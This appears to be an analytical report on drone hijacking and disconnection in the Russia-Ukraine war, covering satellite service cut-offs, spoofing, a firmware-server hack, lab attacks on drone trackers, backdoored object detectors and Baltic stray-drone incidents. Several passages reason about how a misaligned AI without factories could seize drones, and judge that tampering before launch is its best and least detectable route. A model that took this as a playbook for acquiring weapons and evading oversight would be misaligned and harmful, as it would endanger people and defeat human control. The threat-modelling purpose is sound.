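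Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes a senior American official denying that the president had made any such request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the government decides how Starshield is used.

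Service returned on 24 October, but in November President Zelensky reported new limits along the whole front and in occupied territory, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reports that SpaceX blamed technical problems. By 27 November Zelensky said the system worked normally in government-held areas but not in occupied ones, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Together, the cases show that satellite service operators can cut off drones by account, speed and location.

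The effect on Ukraine was severe. Kuragina cites Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public sources. It recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the average for the previous month. One Ukrainian commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Cook (2026) adds in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the 160-kilometre limit halved the usable speed of some of the most common drones, including interceptors that have to catch jet-powered Shaheds.

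The 71% figure covers a single day, and strike counts vary with the weather and the fighting. It probably also overstates the fall in actual hits, because counts of this kind rely on published video, which travels over the same satellite link as the commands. If a drone lost its connection in the last few seconds and still hit a truck, its crew would have no recording to publish.

South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026) reports that Russian forces have also brought in strong jammers against Starlink to protect their rear areas. Both armies wanted Starlink because it is harder to jam than an ordinary drone radio. By relying on it, they accepted the risk that a distant company or government could switch off the link for every drone at once.

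### Shaheds and false positions

The basic Shahed is already a disconnected drone. Its crew enters the coordinates of a target, and the drone flies there with no operator, using satellite navigation backed up by sensors that track its own movement. A spoofer can mislead it by sending false satellite signals, without breaking into its systems. If a false signal indicates a position 10 kilometres east of the drone's real one, the drone will correct its course and end up about 10 kilometres too far west. If it flies out of the spoofer's range early enough, it may pick up the real signal and return to its route.

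Ukraine has used spoofing since at least 2024, and its air force regularly lists some Shaheds as lost from radar or as having left Ukrainian airspace, separately from those it shot down. These totals are not a count of successful spoofing, because they can include drones that broke down, drones that ordinary jamming sent astray, and cheap decoys that ran out of fuel. Ukraine also has reason to credit its own electronic warfare. Euromaidan Press says that Ukrainian equipment could "ground or misdirect" drones, but not how many it grounded and how many it misdirected. Misdirection is clearly common, but the number of spoofed Shaheds is unknown. Russian interference has had a similar effect on Ukrainian drones, some of which have strayed towards NATO countries.

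A live video link can help against spoofing, because the pilot can see when the terrain on the screen doesn't match the reported position. In August 2026, a Russian operator with the call sign Lev, who flies a heavy agricultural drone, told the Russian state news outlet Vesti that when someone tried to "intercept" his drone, the picture disappeared or the aircraft headed for the wrong coordinates. He said he then switched off satellite guidance and flew by hand. He called these takeover attempts, but jamming the video or spoofing the navigation would have looked the same to him. Flying by hand would not have helped much if he had lost the picture completely.

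Starlink and mesh radio let a remote pilot guide the Shahed to moving targets. They also gave it some protection against spoofing, because the pilot might notice a false position. Shaheds flown over Starlink lost both advantages when SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals.

### Iran's captured drones

The most famous claim of a seized military drone dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying from Afghanistan and looked almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the aircraft's communications, which made it fall back on its autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials said that the aircraft had malfunctioned.

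Iran certainly captured the RQ-170, but why the aircraft came down remains unknown. Iran's account is possible, but American military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to forge than civilian ones, and nobody outside the two governments knows what the RQ-170 was using that day. A malfunction would make the aircraft's good condition harder to explain, although an unmanned aircraft that loses power can sometimes glide to a fairly soft landing. Both governments also had an obvious interest in their own version.

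By Iran's account, the Iranians used the aircraft's own lost-link rule and a false map position to bring it down where they wanted, with nobody flying it. That would still count as commandeering, but they could not have sent the aircraft on a new mission this way.

Iran made a similar claim in November 2026. *Iranian security forces capture intruding drone intact in Sistan and Baluchestan* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that security forces "seized control" of a drone in the country's south-east and brought it down undamaged. An undamaged drone would be consistent with a takeover, but also with jamming, if the drone was programmed to land when it lost its control link.

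### The attack on the "1001" servers

In July 2025 attackers gained access to a system that supplied software to a very large number of drones. A Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front makes "1001", a modified firmware for camera drones from the Chinese company DJI. It removes height limits and no-fly zones, stops the drone from broadcasting its identity, and lets it fly without satellite navigation to avoid spoofing. Technicians at hundreds of service centres install it from special laptops, which receive updates from the group's servers.

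Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* gives the fullest account. The attackers got into the servers, put a false message on the laptops' screens and shut the servers down. The group told the service centres to disconnect their laptops until further notice. Nobody claimed responsibility, but Shakirov thinks Ukrainian military intelligence is a reasonable guess.

By the end of May 2025 the network claimed to have modified 250,000 drones. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* gives the developers' earlier figure of about 200,000 in March. Both totals come from the group itself, and at least one outside expert has called them unverifiable. They include every drone ever modified, many of which must have been lost by then. A more useful measure of the damage is Shakirov's estimate that a pause would have delayed about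 500 to 560 drones a day, though Russia had other ways to modify them.

The attackers did not take over any drones. To do so, they would have needed to alter the firmware and have technicians install it without noticing. The developers say they checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. However, they had reason to reassure their users, and the check, as reported, did not cover earlier weeks. Still, the false message is good evidence that the attackers wanted disruption, because someone planning to use the drones later would not have announced the break-in.

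Claims about similar attacks tend to become exaggerated as they are repeated. In February 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence and a group of volunteer hackers took credit for an attack on another Russian firmware project. Shakirov says users could not update their controllers, but Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same operation, says the Russian military lost access to its drones. After a July 2025 attack on the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group, the attackers said thousands of drones would not reach the front soon, while the company told a Russian news channel it was working normally. The Record could not verify the attackers' claims.

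### Would disconnection have helped?

The table compares these cases with the three alternatives to an ordinary link. It also includes the Ukrainian unit, described earlier, that crashed Russian drones by imitating their controllers.

| Case | Way in | Drones affected | Would fibre close it? | Would terminal guidance? | Would full disconnection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink outage, July 2025 | Service provider | Unknown, whole front | Yes, at short range | Only after lock-on | Yes |
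| Russian Starlink cut-off, February 2026 | Service provider | Unknown, thousands of terminals | Yes, at short range | Only after lock-on | Yes |
| Starshield limits, from October 2026 | Service provider | Unknown | Yes, at short range | Only after lock-on | Yes |
| Russian jamming of Starlink, 2026 | Radio link | Unknown | Yes, at short range | Only after lock-on | Yes |
| Imitated controllers | Radio link | Not stated | Yes | Only after lock-on | Yes |
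| Spoofed Shaheds | Satellite navigation | Unknown, probably many | No, too far to fly | Only if the drone still gets near its target | Not while it uses satellites |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Disputed | 1 | No, too far to fly | Not applicable | No, on Iran's account |
| "1001" servers, July 2025 | Software distribution | None seized, up to about 560 a day delayed | No | No | No |

Full disconnection would have blocked every incident that came through a radio link or a service provider. But nearly all of those were cases of denial, and in the one exception the drones fell to the ground. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one, that disconnection protects a fleet from being switched off. Disconnection may also stop an intruder from steering the drones, but there are hardly any cases to test that.

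False satellite signals can still mislead a drone that has no operator, as the Shaheds show. The AI-equipped Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia avoided this by navigating from stored images. Cutting the link does not close the route used in the firmware attack, which exists before take-off. An intruder who altered a disconnected drone's software could not change the plan in flight and would be limited to what the software could do on its own.

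Fibre would have been little use to the drones that depended on Starlink, because they flew 80 kilometres or more behind the lines and the longest spools reach only 40 or 50. Terminal guidance would have helped only the drones that had already found a target. For mid-range strikes, the real alternatives to a satellite link are another long-distance link or more autonomy, so a cut-off by a supplier pushes an army towards autonomy much as jamming does. Kuragina expects Ukraine to combine another link with more autonomy. Members of a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that they had known "sooner or later this day would come".

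### Why a seized fleet might stay secret

No published account describes an outsider taking over a whole fleet and using it. Such a seizure would have been hard to hide in this war, because Russian bloggers, who complained about Starlink almost as soon as it failed, would surely have noticed hundreds of their own side's drones attacking Russian troops. The lack of any such report is fairly good evidence that no seizure on that scale has happened.

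The public record is much weaker evidence about small or quiet intrusions. A state that finds a way into enemy drones has good reason to say nothing, because the enemy will repair the flaw once it knows. The Ukrainian unit that imitated Russian controllers could do so only for a time. Attackers might also use their access only to watch the video, or save it for a more important operation. The victims may not know about the intrusion, since a drone crashed by a hijacker looks much like one crashed by jamming.

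Publicity also distorts the record in the other direction, because attackers have reasons to claim more than they did. Iran gains prestige from a captured aircraft whether or not it took control of the aircraft in flight, and hackers who have already shut down a server lose nothing by boasting. Denial of service is also easier to see than seizure or deception. When Starlink went down, hundreds of thousands of people knew within hours.

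Drone takeovers may also be rare because the armies have little motive to attempt them. FPV drones are cheap and both armies can build more of their own, so making an enemy drone crash is nearly as useful as stealing it and far easier. A misaligned AI with no factories would have a much stronger reason to take over existing drones. These two well-equipped armies have mostly settled for stopping each other's drones, so the war provides little evidence about how far an intruder that needed the drones themselves could get.

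## Laboratory experiments: deceiving a drone that has no link

An outsider who wants to influence a drone that has no link has to change either what its sensors detect in flight or what its crew loads before launch. Researchers have tried both on consumer drones, simulators and stored images, but not on weapons in service.

### A pattern that draws a drone in

Many consumer drones can follow a person, using the same kind of on-screen tracking box as terminal guidance. The drone steers to keep the box in the middle of the picture and at its original size, so if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer.

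Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this rule with a printed umbrella. The person whom the drone was following opened the umbrella and pointed it at the camera, and the tracker locked on to a small part of the pattern. The drone then closed in until that part looked as tall as the person had. Simple camera geometry gives the distance at which it should stop:

new distance = old distance × *r* × λ

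Here *r* is the fraction of the umbrella's height that the box covers, and λ is the umbrella's height divided by the person's. If both are one half, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 3 metres.

The researchers tried this on a drone they had built and on three consumer models. They set three distance thresholds: 9 metres, close enough for a person to catch the drone with a net gun; 6 metres, close enough for a projector to interfere with its camera; and half a metre, which they counted as a crash.

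| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research drone, best patterns | 6 to 12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

The perfect scores make the method look better than it is. The research drone never flew, and an experimenter instead carried it forward by hand until the box regained its original size. The researchers also knew exactly which tracker it ran, and they tested the pattern with a person and place they had already filmed to design it. But the hardware was realistic, since the drone carried a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family as the computers in the Molniya wrecks.

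The consumer drones are a better guide, because they were tested in flight and the researchers did not know their software. But each model made only ten flights, so a result of 60% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88%. Only one of the patterns worked on these drones, and it looked rather like a standing person. Hiding behind a plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so the pattern mattered.

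The patterns work much better when the attacker knows which tracker the drone uses. On recorded video, the most effective patterns scored 54% on average against the tracker Xie and colleagues had designed them for, and 4% against other trackers. Patterns with a human shape scored 13% against other trackers. The effect weakened when the umbrella pointed more than about 10 degrees away from the camera, and fell sharply at 30 degrees.

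Drawing a drone closer helps against a police or surveillance drone, but not against one already diving at its target. To survive an attack by a drone using terminal guidance, the target has to make the software lose its lock or shift the lock to something else.

### Moving the lock to another target

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to move the tracker's lock. Many camera drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. Certain sounds disturb the gyroscope, and the gimbal then corrects for movement that never happened. This swings the camera, and the tracker may lock onto a neighbouring person or vehicle.

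In simulations with five trackers and models of two commercial gimbals, the trackers switched to the wrong target in 75% of trials and either switched or lost their target in 94%. The researchers then hovered a commercial drone about 5 metres above two people walking. In ten trials, the drone's own tracker switched targets six times and lost its target another two times. The paper's headline figure for real-world tests is higher, at 95.5%, but ten of the eleven results in that average come from a drone standing on a platform.

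The attacker also had a great deal of help in the flying test. The researchers had studied an identical gimbal beforehand, fixed the sound device and a motion sensor to the drone, and tracked the positions of the drone and both people throughout. A separate loudspeaker also worked in a bench test, but it stood only about 10 centimetres from the gimbal. In simulation, the tracker switched between pedestrians much less often when the drone flew at 20 metres instead of 10, or when the camera recorded 60 frames a second instead of 30.

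This method looks impractical at the front. Anyone who can attach a device to an enemy drone before launch can do simpler things to it, and FPV drones usually have a fixed camera with no gimbal to disturb. The result about trackers may matter more. Trackers that compare the target's appearance switched to the other person more often than trackers that rely mainly on movement, because they found that person instead of losing the target. A tracker that rarely loses its lock may therefore be easier to divert.

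Some experiments are entirely digital. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) tests an attack on drone trackers by making tiny changes to the pixels of recorded videos. Someone on the ground cannot edit the pixels inside a passing drone, so the test is evidence of a weakness in the software but not of a usable defence.

A drone that selects its own targets can also be deceived through its software, which must first recognise something as a target. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on or around cars. The patterns reduced an aerial detector's confidence that it had found an object by 25 to 85%. A reduction of 85% could easily put a car below the score the software requires to count it as a target.

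### Navigating by camera

Some disconnected drones also navigate by camera. *Skypart* (2026) proposes matching the drone's slanted view to a satellite image as a way to navigate when satellite navigation is jammed or spoofed. Another method, visual-inertial odometry, combines camera images with motion-sensor readings to estimate how far the drone has moved. Its small errors add up over the flight.

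Both methods can fail without an attacker. *ReLATE* (2026) warns that good results on clear images do not guarantee stable ones in bad weather, and that many tests cover only a few conditions or a single set of images. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, studied drones in places with repetitive or featureless surfaces, where odometry drifts. Their drone made its own landmarks by dropping markers or marking walls, which cut the position error by about 35% in a corridor. Flying slowly also helped in simulation. An attack drone cannot do either very well, and snow or a large ploughed field might disrupt its navigation.

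There is less evidence on deliberate deception, and it is older. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) summarises work by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who used printed patches to badly distort an odometry system's estimate of the distance it had travelled, both in simulation and in real tests. In *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks* (2022), a pattern on a billboard kept a simulated car from reaching its destination. A billboard at a junction fills much of a car's view, but it would be a tiny part of what a drone sees when comparing whole landscapes over a 50-kilometre flight. A printed pattern also affects only the drones that see it, while a satellite spoofer can mislead every receiver within range.

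### From the test field to the front

A drone's speed is probably the biggest obstacle to using these methods in combat. The umbrellas worked at up to 20 metres and perhaps at 30 or 40. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, and a Hornet at its top speed takes about a third of a second. Even if the tracker then lost its target, the drone's momentum might carry it close enough to do damage.

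A bigger pattern would give more time. By the same geometry, a sheet ten times as wide as the umbrella would fill as much of the camera's picture at 200 metres as the umbrella does at 20, giving 12 seconds against the slower drone and nearly 4 against the Hornet. But the sheet would have to face the drone, stay fairly clean and work in rain and smoke, and the published tests do not cover those conditions.

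Ukraine may be able to learn how a drone's tracker works in advance, though assuming such knowledge seems unrealistic for a sealed consumer product. It has recovered intact Molniyas with unencrypted files. If those files include the trained network, Ukrainian engineers could design patterns against the exact software that Russia flies, at least until Russia changes it.

These tests therefore show that printed objects can mislead trackers, but not that they would protect a truck from an attack drone. A useful trial would involve flying a captured drone at full speed towards a patterned target in different weather. Any army that has run such a trial has good reason to keep the results secret.

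### A detector with a hidden rule

The other way to deceive the drone is to tamper with the object detector its crew loads onto it. A detector learns from thousands of pictures in which people have marked and labelled the objects. An attacker can add training pictures that contain a particular cue and have false labels. The detector then learns its ordinary task plus an extra rule, called a backdoor, that applies only when the cue appears. Normal tests use pictures without the cue, so the backdoor does not affect the score and the detector passes.

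In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for six kinds of misbehaviour, such as mislabelling objects or failing to detect them, with an ordinary mug as the cue. When the mug was in the picture, the detectors misbehaved as intended about 94% of the time on average. On ordinary pictures, five of the six lost 0.1 to 2.2 points from an accuracy score of 72, which a buyer would hardly notice. The sixth lost nearly 8 points, enough that a careful buyer might notice.

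Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker with complete control of the training, such as a dishonest supplier of ready-made models. They also pasted the mug into the test pictures digitally and ran everything on a workstation. A real mug seen from a moving drone would be small, blurred and perhaps in shadow. *CIS-BA* (2025) says that cues that depend on image editing lose much of their effect in the real world, and *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) identifies lighting and rain as problems for earlier methods.

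The closest military test gave much weaker results. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO assembled 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a coloured patch in some of the training pictures and labelled everything in those pictures as a truck. The attack succeeded at most 52% of the time, and this required altering 40% of the training pictures. The detector's score on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 72, so its owner would probably have noticed. With 20% of the training pictures altered, the attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

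Even the 52% may overstate the effect of the patch. The detector often labelled vehicles in ordinary pictures as "trucks" at a similar or higher rate, because so many false labels had confused it. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but the attacker's position probably explains part of it. TNO's attacker slips pictures into someone else's training collection, while Liu and colleagues' attacker delivers the finished model. The second case is more relevant to an army that downloads a free detector and adapts it. Serhii Beskrestnov's account of the Molniya fits that practice, since YOLOv5 is free to download, but there is no evidence that anyone tampered with Russia's copy.

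None of these backdoor experiments ran on a drone. Engineers usually compress a network to fit on a small computer by storing its numbers less precisely, which creates a further problem. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated a backdoor that stays dormant in the full-precision model and becomes active after compression with a widely used commercial tool. An army that inspects only the original before loading the compressed version could miss the backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that compression also breaks defences against ordinary backdoors.

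TNO has made some progress on defence with a tool that looks for patches in training pictures. Given one clean and one altered picture from the military set, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. It would probably do worse with an everyday object, such as a mug, in place of a patch, and it can't help a buyer who receives only the finished model.

The American intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on methods for inspecting finished models for backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that the most successful method was to work backwards from the model to find the cue, although this takes a lot of computing. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. They also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses by accident,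 for example by associating cows with grass. An enemy who discovers such a weakness could exploit it without having tampered with the model.

### One place or every drone

A corrupted model can mislead more drones than a pattern that deceives cameras, because the pattern affects only the drones that pass it, while the owner copies the model to many drones. Suppose 1,000 drones fly to 100 places, ten to each. A pattern at one of those places that works 60% of the time misleads six drones. A backdoor in all 1,000 that works 40% of the time misleads 400, if the cue that triggers it is present at every place.

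That condition seriously limits backdoors. If the cue is rare, the model passes its tests, but somebody has to put the cue where the drones will see it. A common cue works everywhere but is likely to turn up in testing. The most dangerous cue would be common at the front and missing from the test pictures, such as a marking that one army paints on its vehicles.

An altered mission file needs no cue. A drone that does not check its files will fly wherever they specify, so altering the file comes closer to commandeering the drone than anything in these experiments. A backdoor in a detector can change only what the drone recognises. But crews load a new mission for each flight, so one altered file may reach only a few drones. A backdoor could reach more, because a whole production run may share the same detector, much as many camera drones shared the "1001" firmware.

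Digital signatures would help against some of these attacks. A drone that accepts only signed files will reject a mission that an intruder has changed after signing. But a signature proves only who approved a file, so the drone will still accept a backdoored model if its owner signed it without knowing about the backdoor.

Tampering before launch is therefore the more promising route for an intruder, including a misaligned AI, who wants many drones. Disconnection also makes the tampering harder to discover. A crew with live video might see its drone turn away from a tank for no obvious reason, and could ground the rest. Without video, the crew would know only that the tank was still there, which fog, a bad fuse or a wrong turn could equally explain.

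## Incident reports: drones that strayed and could not be called back

In 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland repeatedly crossed into Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. All four countries belong to NATO and support Ukraine, so Ukraine had strong reason to call the drones back, but there is no report that it ever did. The flights are therefore some of the best public evidence on whether the owner of a long-range drone can stop it after launch.

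### From a Lithuanian lake to a government crisis

On 23 March a drone probably bound for the oil terminal at Primorsk crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* reports that Lithuanian radar did not detect it. Two days later, during an attack on the port of Ust-Luga, one drone exploded in Latvia's Krāslava district and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Nobody was hurt and the station kept supplying electricity. Ust-Luga is about 25 kilometres from the Estonian border, according to Reuters' *Estonia says drone enters from Russia, hits power station, ERR reports* (2026), so a drone there does not have to stray far to enter Estonia. Four more drones came down in Finland in March and April.

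On 7 May three drones entered Latvia from Russia. One hit an oil depot in Rēzekne and damaged four empty tanks, another crashed, and the third flew out again, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). The depot is 40 kilometres inside the country. Officials first said they had held fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026).

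Prime Minister Evika Siliņa complained that anti-drone systems had not arrived fast enough, and Defence Minister Andris Sprūds resigned on 10 May. His party then withdrew its support from the coalition, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), the incident exposed deep tensions within the coalition, so the drone may have triggered resignations that had deeper causes.

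On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. NATO told Reuters that jets on its Baltic mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). A French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to UNITED24 Media (*Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace*, 2026).

During the night before 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-west Russia, and Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia told people to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania. Euronews' *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics*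 (2026) adds that dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving in from Belarus.

### How many drones strayed

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts every episode from the start of 2025 to about 21 May 2026 in which drones reportedly entered Baltic airspace or were found on the ground. Twelve were in Latvia, seven in Lithuania and five in Estonia. Nine took place in 2025 and at least 15 in less than five months of 2026. The outlet says the total is likely an undercount, because the authorities often did not specify how many aircraft had crossed. The total includes Ukrainian drones, Russian drones and drones of uncertain origin.

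Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports newer figures from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. By the start of December he had counted 39 Ukrainian drones on 12 days, including six drones that fell in Estonia. The 12 days are more comparable than the 39 drones to Novaya Gazeta Europe's episodes. Herem's count may be low, because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Nobody knows when the drone whose wreckage lay near Aakre on 24 August had arrived.

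Herem compared the 39 drones that crossed into Estonia with the thousands that Ukraine had sent against Russian targets near the country. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% crossed.

Public alerts are a poor measure of how many drones stray into a country's airspace. On 15 May the Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in and around Helsinki to stay indoors, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). The armed forces later said that nothing had violated Finnish airspace, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

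Russian drones have entered the same airspace for different reasons. OSW lists a Shahed that crashed in Latvia in September 2024 and two incursions into Lithuania by Gerberas, another Russian type, in July 2025. All were probably heading for Ukraine. A Russian drone also hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați in May 2026, wounding two people.

### How a lost position becomes a border crossing

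A long-range drone usually follows a route that its crew entered before launch and checks its position by satellite. If a jammer drowns out the satellite signal, the drone can fall back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed, gyroscopes measure its turns, and the autopilot adds these up to estimate the drone's position. This needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but the autopilot has nothing to check its estimate against, and small errors build up. An accelerometer that reads a thousandth of a metre per second squared too high puts the estimate off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten, because the error grows with the square of the time.

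On a long flight, an error in direction can do more harm. If the drone's heading is wrong by a steady angle, then

distance off course = distance flown × tan(heading error)

A steady error of 1 degree over 600 kilometres therefore puts the drone about 10.5 kilometres off course, while its estimated position is still exactly on its route. Over the same distance, an error of 2.4 degrees would carry a drone bound for Ust-Luga the 25 kilometres to the Estonian border. An error of 3.8 degrees would put a drone meant to fly along the Latvian border 40 kilometres inside Latvia, as far as Rēzekne.

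Wind can make this worse. Good inertial sensors register a sideways push, but a simpler autopilot that relies on compass heading and airspeed does not. A steady crosswind of 5 metres per second would carry such a drone 18 kilometres sideways in an hour. Something similar may have happened in Finland. Lehto (2026) reports in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* that Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong satellite jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown all four drones off course.

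Spoofing gives the drone a false position instead of none, and the autopilot leaves the route by trying to correct it.

Terrain matching, which compares the ground below with stored images, can limit the drift. Axe (2026) writes in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* that Ukrainian firms borrowed the method from systems American industry developed decades ago. Each match resets the error, so the error depends on how far the drone has flown since the last one. With a match every 50 kilometres, a drone with a 1-degree heading error would never be more than about 900 metres off course.

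Image matches are hard to find over water or snow. A drone flying north to Ust-Luga may pass close to Lake Peipus, which covers about 3,500 square kilometres of the Estonian–Russian border. In early April, Finnish border guards found one of the stray drones on lake ice. A drone that has drifted far may also be over ground for which its crew loaded no images.

### Diversion or side effect?

On 30 March a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman called Russian electronic warfare the "most likely cause" of the first drone crashes in Finland, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Blames Russian Electronic Warfare for Drones Crashing in Finland*. By 31 March Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said "with certainty" that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones in every case. He cited intelligence data, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv accuses Russia of redirecting drones into Finland and Baltics* (2026),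 but outsiders have not been able to examine it. In June President Zelensky spoke more cautiously of "isolated cases due to electronic warfare", as European Pravda's *Zelenskyy explains how Ukraine can help Baltic states deal with stray drones* (2026) reports.

Deliberate diversion is technically possible. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* explains that spoofing can sometimes send a drone to chosen coordinates, whereas jamming is much less controllable. Russia would also gain from friction between Ukraine and its neighbours. But it would interfere with these drones anyway to protect its ports, even if none strayed into Estonia. Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War considers both accident and intent possible, according to Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe*.

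Colonel Uku Arold of the Estonian Defence Forces said that on 31 March some drones flew in straight lines and others did not, which suggested Russian countermeasures, according to Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach*. A bent track could be a sign of spoofing, but the drone may also have made a planned turn, or lost the satellite signal and found it again.

Russia's transmitters in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, were probably too far away to have misled the drones that crashed in Estonia, Finland and eastern Latvia. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters there in May, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. A signal could plausibly reach an airliner at that distance, but the Krāslava drone flew at only about 500 metres. Because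 of the Earth's curvature, a transmitter near the ground cannot reach a drone at that height from much more than 100 kilometres away. Auvere is nearly 700 kilometres from Kaliningrad. Whatever misled the drones may have been near the ports or along the route.

The Finnish investigation provides the best evidence about the cause, because the investigators had the wreckage and completed their work. They blamed jamming and wind. Finland has reasons to avoid blaming Ukraine, but accusing Russia of steering the drones would have shifted more of the blame away from Ukraine, and the investigators did not do so.

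Some of the drones may have malfunctioned. Herem lists human and technical errors in setting routes among the possible causes. He has no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November and entered Estonia near Krabi. BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected* (2026), a summary of a BBC article, describes electronic warfare and the drones' own technical features as possible causes, with no definitive evidence for either.

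Russia claims that the Baltic states deliberately let Ukraine use their airspace. Its foreign intelligence service said in May that Latvia had agreed to let Ukraine launch drones from its territory. A Russian diplomat has made a similar accusation against Estonia, according to a Russian state media report, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Nikolaev, 2026). Meduza found no independent confirmation that any of these countries had lent its airspace, and all three deny it.

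The reported flights do not fit Russia's claim well. The drones at Auvere and Rēzekne came in from Russia, which would be a strange route for drones launched in Latvia. The Krabi drone's path across three countries looks more like a corridor, but NATO jets were trying to shoot down a drone over Lithuania that same night. Herem said the surviving parts of drones found in Estonia were not inconsistent with Ukraine's denial.

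A more plausible suspicion is that Ukraine flew its drones just outside NATO airspace. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine was using the Baltic border as a kind of shield, knowing that Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this. If the Swedish source is right, the routes and the jamming both contributed to the incursions, because even a small error can send a drone across a border it is following.

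The evidence suggests that jamming meant to protect the ports was usually the cause. Russia may have diverted some of the drones deliberately, but nobody has published evidence showing which ones.

### Why an oil tank?

Jamming can explain how a drone reached Latvia, but not why it hit an oil tank there. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drone's software had recognised the tanks. He said some long-range drones search for pre-programmed targets, and the tanks in Rēzekne may have looked like those in Russia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that officials had no direct confirmation of this.

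The theory would be stronger if two drones had hit the same place. Kyiv Post, citing Latvia's public broadcaster, reports that two drones crashed near the depot, on 7 and 8 May. But the Latvian defence ministry says that both crashed on 7 May and that searchers had found debris from only one at the depot. Just Security reports that the other crashed in a field.

A stray drone would be very unlikely to hit an oil depot by accident, since depots cover a tiny part of eastern Latvia. At least 16 stray drones came down in the four countries, including those that jets shot down, and two of them hit energy sites. The hit on the Auvere chimney is easier to explain as chance, because the chimney is a tall obstacle in the path of a low-flying drone.

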